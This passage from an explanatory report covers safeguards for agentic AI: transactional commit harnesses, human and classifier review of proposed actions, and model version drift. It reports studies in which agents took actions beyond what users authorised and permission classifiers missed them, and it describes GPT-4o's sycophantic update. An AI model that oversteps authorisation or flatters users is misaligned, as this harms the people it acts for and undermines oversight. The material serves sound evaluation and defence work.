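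If a service doesn't accept such keys, the harness must look for an existing refund before it retries, and pass the case to a person if it can't tell whether the refund went through. *AID-Guard* (2026) formalizes this by requiring each reservation to end in either one effect or certified evidence that no effect occurred.

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) measured how much lost replies affect agents on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench. In one test, 10% of tool calls could take effect and then report an error. Agents without protection finished 30% of tasks cleanly, compared with 63% for agents using their system, Atomix.

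### Cordon's rule for a whole task

A check on one refund can miss a problem that arises from several steps together. Suppose an assistant for employees reads the confidential staff note, summarises it and emails the summary to a customer. Each step may be allowed, but the email still reveals the note's contents, even if the summary repeats none of its sentences.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, treat the whole task as a transaction T. Their software, Cordon, records which results came from which earlier ones, so it can trace the email back to the note. Changes to local files go into a temporary copy. Messages, payments and other external effects wait in an outbox, each with its destination, content, approval status and idempotency key. The commit rule is

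commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

C_t stands for the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy at time t. E is the set of external effects, and W and D are the local writes and deletions. A task may commit only if it is valid under the current rules, its external effects have not left the outbox, and the software can still restore the local files. An approval covers one action, one destination and a limited time.

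Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action. Unprotected agents committed all 45. Imitations of nine existing kinds of defence, such as tool-call checks and output filters, stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commitment. The researchers tested each imitation on only its own five workflows, so a company that combined several defences might do better than this total suggests. They also designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks.

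All 45 workflows were harmful, so they can't show how often Cordon blocks legitimate work. On ordinary tasks from τ-bench, agents succeeded 90% of the time with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they succeeded 100% of the time with or without it. Cordon does not seem to interfere much with legitimate work, though each test used only part of its benchmark.

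Cordon undid local changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its work in all 15 trials. Two common commands in Git, a tool that tracks file versions, left a median of 73 differences behind, and the agent could not resume its work in any trial. A more thorough Git cleanup succeeded in 12 trials but failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions. These results apply only to files that Cordon controls. Once a payment or message leaves the outbox, Cordon can only record it and help staff deal with the consequences.

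### Atomix and the email that cannot come back

Most harnesses treat an action as final when the tool returns. Atomix separates running a tool from making its effects final. In one example from the paper, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. The bookings happen immediately because the agent needs real confirmations to continue and the bookings can be cancelled later. Atomix holds the email and reports it to the agent as queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

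When all calls have returned, the harness seals the transaction, so the agent can't add anything to it. Atomix then waits until no earlier work can still affect the same records. Each transaction has a place e(T) in a common order, and R(T) is the set of records it read or may change. For each record r, frontier(r) marks how far the harness has confirmed that earlier work is finished. The transaction may commit when

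frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

If one agent is already cancelling order 977, a second agent's refund has to wait. If the cancellation makes the second agent's information out of date, Atomix aborts the refund and restarts it from the new state.

With errors on 30% of tool calls, Atomix completed 57% of the τ-bench retail tasks cleanly, while six of the seven alternatives managed at most 7%. The seventh, which restores a saved state and repeats the work, reached 53%, which is no real difference with 30 tasks. The two methods differed more clearly on emails. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which the agent's work failed and its email should not have gone out:

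| Method | Emails sent wrongly |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and repeating | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with email wrongly classed as undoable | 300 |

Two older methods also sent no emails wrongly, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not prevent wrong emails by blocking legitimate ones.

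Rollback can't recall an email because it restores only data that the system controls. Restoring the retailer's database can remove the record that the assistant sent a message, but the customer's mail provider still has the message, and the customer may have read it. Repeating the work from a saved state can also send a second copy. The only remedy is to send a correction. Zhai and colleagues therefore class a sent email as compensable, while Mohammadi and colleagues class it as irreversible. Either can be right, depending on the email, because a correction fixes a wrong delivery date well enough but can't undo the disclosure of the staff note.

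Mohammadi and colleagues report that Atomix adds microseconds to a tool call. In a test with four agents competing for the same records, it caused no waiting, while locking the whole workflow caused an average wait of 112 milliseconds. The prototype runs in a single process, and it can't make several irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If a refund and an email both leave the queue and the second action fails, the first has already happened. The retailer should issue the refund before sending the email, because it can send a missing email later. Sending the email first risks telling the customer about a refund that then fails.

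Atomix controls when effects may settle but does not check whether anyone authorised them. When Santos-Grueiro ran it with checks on the record but not on the approval, it released ten publications, six of them without valid authority. Adding CommitGate blocked those six and still allowed the other four.

### Confirmation in AWS's services

Companies that don't want to build all of this can start with existing products. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes two features of Amazon Bedrock Agents. With user confirmation, the agent pauses before calling a chosen function and sends the function's name and arguments to the company's application, which asks the user for a yes or no. With return of control, the application receives the call itself and can show it to someone, check it, change it or reject it.

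User confirmation works when the user is the right person to approve the action. A customer can confirm a delivery address, but would almost always approve their own refund. For the retailer, return of control is better because its application can send the request to Priya and run the recheck before payment. Return of control applies to a whole group of functions, so the retailer should keep order lookups in a different group from refunds. Otherwise its application would have to handle every lookup too.

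If the approval comes from someone outside the conversation, AWS suggests its workflow service, Step Functions. The workflow sends a token to an approval application and pauses. When the reviewer decides, the application returns the token with the result, and the workflow continues or stops. For approvals that take hours, AgentCore Runtime lets an agent acknowledge the request and continue the approval process in the background. A program that just waits for the reviewer can block the service's health check, causing the session to end after 15 minutes.

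AWS recommends a time limit on every approval. If no one responds in time, the workflow can ask another reviewer or fall back to a safe default, usually blocking the action, but the retailer should never treat a missing response as approval. These functions pause the workflow, but the retailer still has to write code that ties the approval to the exact refund, checks that the facts are current and prevents a second payment.

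### Delay, and software without drafts

The software checks take little time compared with waiting for people. When Chen and colleagues had every risky action approved, the average task took 31.4 seconds with Cordon and 25.6 without it, an increase of 23%. Excluding the waits, tasks were about a quarter faster with Cordon because the agents made fewer calls to the model. The waits therefore averaged only about 12 seconds, whereas a manager in a meeting could take hours to approve an action.

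A longer wait also makes it more likely that an approval goes out of date. If relevant facts change at random at an average rate λ, the probability of a change within time t is

1 − e^(−λt).

Suppose the facts behind a refund change once every ten days on average. The probability that they have changed is under 0.1% after ten minutes, but nearly 10% after a day. The risk is higher when many people work on the same record. When 16 programs tried to change one record at the same time in Santos-Grueiro's tests, only one succeeded, because its change invalidated the permits of the other 15.

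The retailer can limit the delay by staging only the actions that need it. Order lookups and eligible refunds up to $200 run immediately. AWS also describes standing approvals, where a reviewer approves a pattern of actions once. It advises limiting each approval to specific commands or arguments and making it easy to revoke. A standing approval for replacing a lost parcel worth under $50 would be reasonable, but one for "all refunds" would remove the review altogether.

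Some software has no draft state, so requests take effect immediately. The harness can still hold a request in its own outbox, as Atomix does with emails. The preview is then only the harness's prediction, so it may leave out a fee that the other system adds. The tool's reply must also indicate that the action is waiting. If it returns only "success", the assistant may tell the customer that the money is on its way while Priya is still deciding.

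Holding the request does not work if the agent needs a result, such as a booking number, for its next step. In that case, the retailer can look for a reversible version of the action, such as making a booking with free cancellation or moving a file to a bin before deleting it. For changes to files or databases, the agent can work on a copy, and a person can approve the differences.

Preparing an action without committing it is harder on websites that an agent operates by clicking, because some forms save each field as the agent fills it in. Mohammadi and colleagues offer no general way to undo a click on a web page. For such a site, the retailer could have the assistant collect the information and write out the entries for an employee to type in.

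## How well people and automated checks review proposed actions

Holding a refund for review helps only if the reviewer notices when the refund is wrong. The reviewer may be a person, such as Priya, or a second model that checks the first model's proposals. Most of the evidence on how well either reviews actions comes from coding agents, because their users have to approve actions many times a day.

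Claude Code used to ask its users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Its auto mode replaces these prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no check, then reasons at length only about the actions this check flags. Actions that Anthropic considers low-risk skip the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

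### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that supported the decision. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

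The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6, which gives the rest of this table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

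Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. At that rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the classifier missed if their misses were unrelated to the classifier's. They caught 6, which suggests that people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. A retailer that has a person review actions after a classifier should therefore give that person information the classifier lacks.

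Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits what security researchers call approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many harmless prompts stop reading them. The drop may also partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since testers who clicked through quickly may have got that far more often. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

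A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100% in this study, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused. In an earlier test on 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

Anthropic commissioned the study to evaluate its own product and published it in a product announcement. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so they may have paid less attention than they would on a real project. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions. Anthropic still advises people to personally review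 high-stakes changes to production systems.

### What approval rates can and cannot show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Users start 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off.

A careful reviewer could approve 97% of prompts if the other 3% were dangerous. The approval rate alone therefore does not show that people are careless, and Anthropic needed the planted commands to tell whether users were reviewing carefully.

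The 39% figure also doesn't mean that people detect danger better in plans. A developer may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong programming library, does more work than necessary, or no longer matches what they want. Similarly, if Priya rejected 39% of the assistant's draft emails because of their tone, the retailer wouldn't learn whether she notices wrong refunds. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, or how many dangerous plans users accepted. The figure does suggest that people read plans and have opinions about them.

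Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

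Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. People with riskier work may have preferred to approve each action themselves, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety software flagged. Suppose 20 of 10,000 sessions in each mode caused serious harm. If the software flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't rule this out. A fairer test would assign the mode at random and count serious harm in all sessions.

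### Why AmPermBench found far more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an independent test of auto mode on requests whose limits are easy to misjudge. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about routine maintenance, such as restarting services and deleting old files. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job" for a certain ticket, but similar-looking jobs have to keep running. The prompts vary in how clearly they name the target, how many things match the description, and how much damage a mistake would do.

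With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81.0%). Some of these skipped the classifier by design. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it examined and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Auto mode only slightly raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7% with no permission checks to 32.8%.

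The miss rate of auto mode varies enormously with the test:

| Test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases in which an agent went too far at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| AmPermBench, actions the classifier examined | 91 | 70.3% |
| AmPermBench, all actions | 142 | 81.0% |

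In the tester study, the danger was visible in the command. In AmPermBench, whether cancelling a job is right may depend on whose job it is, and the command may not show that. The owner might appear in the results of earlier tool calls, but the classifier doesn't read those. The retailer's refunds have the same problem. A refund for a stranger's order looks as harmless as one for the customer's own, so the ownership check should stay in the refund function.

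Ji and colleagues say their rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Anthropic's figure comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. AmPermBench tested an April 2026 version of auto mode, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings. The benchmark used another model to label unauthorised actions, and its labels matched a human checker's in 44 of 50 cases. Nobody asked people to review the same actions, so the benchmark doesn't show that they would have caught more.

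### Asking for fewer and larger decisions

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask people to approve fewer actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core weakness. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

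Let h_all be the share of dangerous actions that people catch when they review everything, and h_few the share they catch when they review only a selection. If the selection contains a fraction s of all the dangerous actions, reviewing only the selection catches more when

s × h_few > h_all.

With the rates from Anthropic's study, 17% for fresh reviewers and 5% for tired ones, s has to be above about 29%, so a selection rule that finds even a third of the dangerous actions would work better than reviewing everything. These rates may not apply to refunds, and both are so low that the retailer would still need its software checks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a more detailed model and reaches a similar conclusion: sending every action to a reviewer who gets tired can be less safe than sending fewer. That result also comes from modelling, not from an experiment with people.

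The closest experiment with people suggests the opposite. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another relied on a model to review them. A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

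The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But the people who used them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than the model. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide on most of the questionable actions themselves. People had approved 133 of the 148 questionable actions that went ahead.

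Fewer prompts therefore don't automatically make people more careful. But the day was probably too short to test approval fatigue, because 18 prompts is far below the 50 after which Anthropic's testers did worst. The three designs also differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered. The lesson for the retailer is to settle as many cases as possible in advance, as the refund function does, and to keep "ask" for those that need judgment.

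The software also has to choose which actions go to Priya, because agents are unreliable at deciding when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 48 scenarios, both by having them judge a proposed action and by having them carry out the task with tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when it was doing the task, and for one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. This is a problem because AuthorizationBench found that agents that ask first overstep less often. The three models that Pochampally tested with explicit rules followed them almost perfectly, so the prompt should include the approval rules too.

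Larger decisions have a drawback too, because someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later step (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026). If Priya approves "refund the damaged items in this order", she hasn't checked whether the assistant will enter $18 or $180. The software should calculate the refund limit from her decision and check the amount against it. None of these studies compares how often people detect dangerous plans with how often they detect dangerous single actions, so the case for larger decisions rests mainly on the problems with small ones.

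### Showing the exact effect

Better information on the screen seems to help people more than shorter queues do, at least in the one experiment that measured it directly. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv", which sounds fine, but the file contains the raw invoices.

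Each volunteer saw one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description only | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
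| The same facts, plus a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The first three screens gave progressively more information. The last one contained the same facts as the log but connected them in a sentence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." After statistical adjustment, connecting the facts reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the benefit of adding information is clearer than that of summarising it. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either of the last two screens.

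Half of the actions were unsafe, so the volunteers had reason to stay alert. Priya might see one wrong refund in a hundred and be much less alert. A summary also helps only if the software finds the problem. In a separate test, the program that tracked these effects detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

A clearer screen can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Priya's screen should therefore link each statement to the record behind it. For the customer who was in hospital, it might show: "Pays $180 to the original card. The order arrived 41 days ago, 11 days over the limit. The customer reports a hospital stay and has sent no proof."

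Automated reviewers also benefit from seeing an action's effects. The same cleanup command may delete temporary files in one software project and source code in another, depending on each project's scripts. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access. Caper then gives a reviewing model a short report of which files changed and what the command tried to contact. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state.

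They tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command did damage, and on 102 safe versions with the same request and command:

| What the reviewing model saw | Tasks that ended in harm | Safe versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

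With predicted effects, the reviewer prevented harm about as well as it did with observed effects, but it still blocked most of the safe versions. With observed effects, it could tell safe versions from harmful ones. A weaker reviewing model also blocked far fewer safe versions once it saw the observed effects, but it let slightly more harm through, so the reviewer's judgment still matters even when the report is good.

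Wu and colleagues also replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper. The share of the same dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and the share on a broader benchmark fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. They ran both reviewers on an OpenAI model, so the comparison tests auto mode's design, but not with Anthropic's own model.

The retailer could use a trial run when its assistant edits help pages or changes database records. A payment can't have a harmless trial run because it moves real money, so the best substitute for refunds is the software-generated preview in the commit sequence.

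### Choosing who approves

The person who approves an exception should know the rules for exceptions. Priya can recognise that a hospital stay qualifies under the staff note, while an engineer on duty may see only that the amount looks reasonable. The approver also shouldn't benefit from approving it. If the retailer pays support staff a bonus for closing cases quickly, they can earn it most easily by approving every refund.

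*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends both precautions, as well as moving people between tasks so that they don't spend too long supervising agents, but it doesn't measure the effects. Anthropic's study can't show whether knowledge of the case helps, because none of its testers worked on their own projects. A developer who knows which database is live might notice a dangerous command that a stranger would miss. But the same developer may be in a hurry and trust an agent that has worked well for weeks. The retailer could find out by giving the same old cases to support staff and to other employees, and comparing how many errors each group catches.

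### Testing the reviewers

The retailer can measure its reviewers the way Anthropic measured its testers, by planting errors. The harness occasionally adds a refund with a known error to Priya's queue, such as $180 for an item that cost $60. It marks the refund internally so that no money is paid if she approves it, and tells her afterwards whether she caught the error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls these planted errors canaries. Anthropic's study shows that canaries can reveal how much reviewers miss, but none of these works measures whether planting them makes reviewers more careful.

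The errors should vary in difficulty. An item refunded at three times its price tests whether Priya is reading at all, while a customer whose reason falls just outside what the staff note covers tests whether she is applying the note correctly. Auto mode did far better on clearly dangerous commands than on ambiguous requests, and people may also do better on the clear cases. The retailer also has to check how many legitimate refunds Priya refuses.

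A few planted errors per person give only a rough estimate of that person's accuracy. If Priya catches 18 of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. The retailer should therefore pool the whole team's results and use them to improve the process before it judges individuals. If the team catches most errors among the first 20 refunds of a shift but few after the fiftieth, shortening the queues is a better response than reminding reviewers to pay attention.

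## What must be fixed for behaviour to stay the same

Planted errors show how well Priya's team reviews the refunds that the assistant proposes now. If the assistant changes next month, it may propose different refunds, and the results may no longer apply. The same goes for any test of the assistant itself.

The retailer wants the probabilities of a refund, a refusal and a handover to stay the same for each kind of request. Many companies try to achieve this by fixing the model version, which helps, but the model is only one of several layers that determine what the assistant does.

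### The layers that can change

If x is a customer's case, including the order record and the date, and y is an outcome such as a refund, then

P(y | x) = f(x; W, V, S, I, H, T, D, R).

The capital letters stand for these layers:

| Layer | Example of a change | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| W: model weights | New training makes the model more eager to please | Provider |
| V: serving software | The provider changes how its servers pick the next token | Provider |
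| S: settings | The default reasoning effort falls from high to medium | Retailer, or the provider if the retailer relies on defaults |
| I: system prompt | A colleague asks for shorter replies | Retailer |
| H: harness | An update starts dropping older messages | Retailer, or whoever supplies the harness |
| T: tool definitions | Someone rewords the description of the refund tool | Retailer |
| D: source documents | The refund limit rises from 30 to 45 days | Retailer |
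| R: permission rules | The cap on automatic refunds rises from $200 to $500 | Retailer |

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute the probability of each token. Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. The model reads tool definitions when it chooses a tool, which is why privilege labels had an effect in the experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. These definitions are easy to overlook because they look like documentation.

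Fixing only one layer does little to keep behaviour the same. Suppose each of the eight layers has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of changing in a given month, independently of the others. The chance that nothing changes is then 0.9⁸, or 43%. Fixing only the weights raises it to 48%. Fixing every layer except the serving software, which the retailer doesn't control, raises it to 90%.

### Snapshots and aliases

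A snapshot is a fixed release of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot, so a program that calls an alias may get a different model even if the retailer hasn't changed its code.

A model alias can look just like the identifier of a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its identifiers with the 4.6 generation, and it says people commonly mistake the new names for aliases that move. It doesn't update the weights or configuration of an existing snapshot, and it releases any new version under a new identifier.

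Other companies use undated names differently. In spring 2026, OpenAI's `gpt-4o` was an alias for the August 2024 snapshot. Google switches its alias `gemini-flash-latest` to each new release of that model, which may be experimental, after two weeks' notice by email. Google recommends a specific stable model for most production systems, but promises only that such models "usually don't change".

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to short-term signs of user approval, and rolled the update back within four days. The model's weights changed, but it was called GPT-4o throughout. A similar change might make a refund assistant offer exceptions more often to customers who complain.

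This incident shows that a general product name can refer to different weights from one week to the next. It is not evidence that a dated snapshot changed.

### What four providers promise

Providers differ mainly on retirement, when they withdraw a model and the customer has to move to another. The table combines Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and its page on identifiers with the current policies of OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (*Model lifecycle*).

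| Provider | What a fixed identifier covers | What can move | At retirement | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weights and configuration, but not serving software | Undated aliases for models before 4.6 | Requests fail | 60 days for publicly released models |
| OpenAI | A dated snapshot | General names such as `gpt-4o` | Requests fail | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants, sometimes 2 weeks for previews |
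| Microsoft | Weights and interface of generally available versions | Deployments set to upgrade, and the model router | Many deployments switch automatically; others fail | 60 days, or 30 for previews |
| AWS | Depends on the model's developer | No aliases in its lifecycle policy | Requests fail | 6 months for most models, 45 days for the rest |

The AWS periods apply to models launched on its Bedrock service since 7 September 2026. Earlier models stay available for at least 12 months after launch, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

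Microsoft customers with standard deployments can choose one of three upgrade policies. A deployment can move to each new default version, move only when its current version retires, or never move and stop working at retirement. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default. Deployments with reserved capacity never upgrade automatically.

An automatic upgrade can move a deployment to a different generation of model. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on its service on 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1. One of the two was the August 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI will keep running on its own service until 14 January 2027. The retailer therefore has to record which company serves the model as well as the model's identifier.

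Never upgrading automatically is the best policy for the refund assistant. If the retailer misses the retirement date, the assistant stops and customers go to staff, which is expensive, but the retailer will notice the problem. An automatic upgrade would keep the assistant running on a model that nobody at the retailer had tested. A company whose assistant only answers questions about opening hours could reasonably prefer the upgrade to an outage.

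Microsoft's model router picks a model for each request, so it can also change the deployment's behaviour. InfoQ (2026) reports that one update added two candidate models and removed four for customers on the default settings, without a new deployment or version number. Customers can turn on a setting that restricts the router to models they have chosen, which keeps new models out until someone adds them. The retailer has little reason to use a router for refunds, because each model in the set would need its own tests.

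On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 60 days later, on 22 January 2027. That is a short time to replace a model, and a retailer using it would have had to test and install a replacement during the Christmas orders and January returns. Anthropic also lists the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release, so the retailer can plan the move for a quieter month.

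Notice periods can also change, or turn out shorter than expected. Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, an older version of the same policy, set a six-month minimum, qualified by a footnote. OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months ahead, although its stated minimum for generally available models is now six months. OpenAI allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons but doesn't say that either applied here.

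### What a fixed identifier leaves open

Anthropic says that the software around a model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the decoder's sampling logic, can change while the model's identifier and weights stay the same. These updates occasionally produce "minor differences in observable behavior".

In August and September 2025, three serving faults made some of Claude's answers worse. That September, Anthropic reported that a routing error had sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, a misconfiguration had sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug had interfered with the selection of likely tokens. A fixed model identifier did not protect customers from any of these faults, because the weights were correct.

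Microsoft makes the stronger claim that runtime patches for security vulnerabilities don't affect the outputs of its generally available models. The claim covers only security patches, and the rounding effects that Thinking Machines described make it hard to believe for every answer. It is more plausible if it means that the patches won't noticeably shift the distribution of answers.

Anthropic tells customers that if they see unexpected differences under a stable identifier, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. The retailer should check its own layers before accepting that explanation, because it can reverse its own changes.

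Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic removed temperature and two related sampling controls from the version of its programming interface (API) dated 21 October 2026, and a request that includes any of them now returns an error. Under earlier API versions, models from Claude 4.7 onwards already rejected values other than the default. A team that relied on temperature zero to make its tests more repeatable has to test without it. An error is easy to notice, but if a provider changes a default, the program keeps running and only the answers differ. The retailer should therefore set every available option explicitly and record the API version too.

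A provider can withdraw a stored prompt in the same way. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that on 30 November it would shut down its service for hosting reusable prompts, and told customers to move the text into their own code. The retailer should keep its system prompt in its own code from the start.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

For several weeks in spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which touched the model's weights:

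| Change | Layer | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Settings | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A bug that repeatedly discarded earlier reasoning | Harness | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| An instruction to write less | System prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Users could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic added several reminders of this, but most kept the new default. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change, which it called "the wrong tradeoff".

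The bug came from an attempt to make old conversations cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each change. If a user had been away for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted all but the most recent block of reasoning at every later turn. The model had less and less record of its own reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

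The third change limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic wanted to counteract the wordiness of Opus 4.7, which it released on the same day. When engineers later removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks the test had, or whether the 3% means percentage points. It gives no figure for the harm from the other two changes.

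Anthropic's internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, the first of the three problems covered in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. The company accepted the loss in exchange for speed. It misjudged what users wanted, and a larger test set would not have corrected that. The article is therefore not quite right to conclude that internal testing failed to catch any of the three problems.

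The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff all missed it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week after the investigation began. The writing instruction passed several weeks of testing because the original tests didn't cover the kind of task it damaged.

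Because the changes reached different users at different times, the complaints looked like a general and inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. InfoQ also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had begun to edit code earlier and research less beforehand. That fits lower effort and lost reasoning, but session files can't show which layer caused the change. Another user claimed that the writing instruction was still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed it. InfoQ treats the success of this user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but this evidence is weak because it comes from one person and the workaround countered five different habits.

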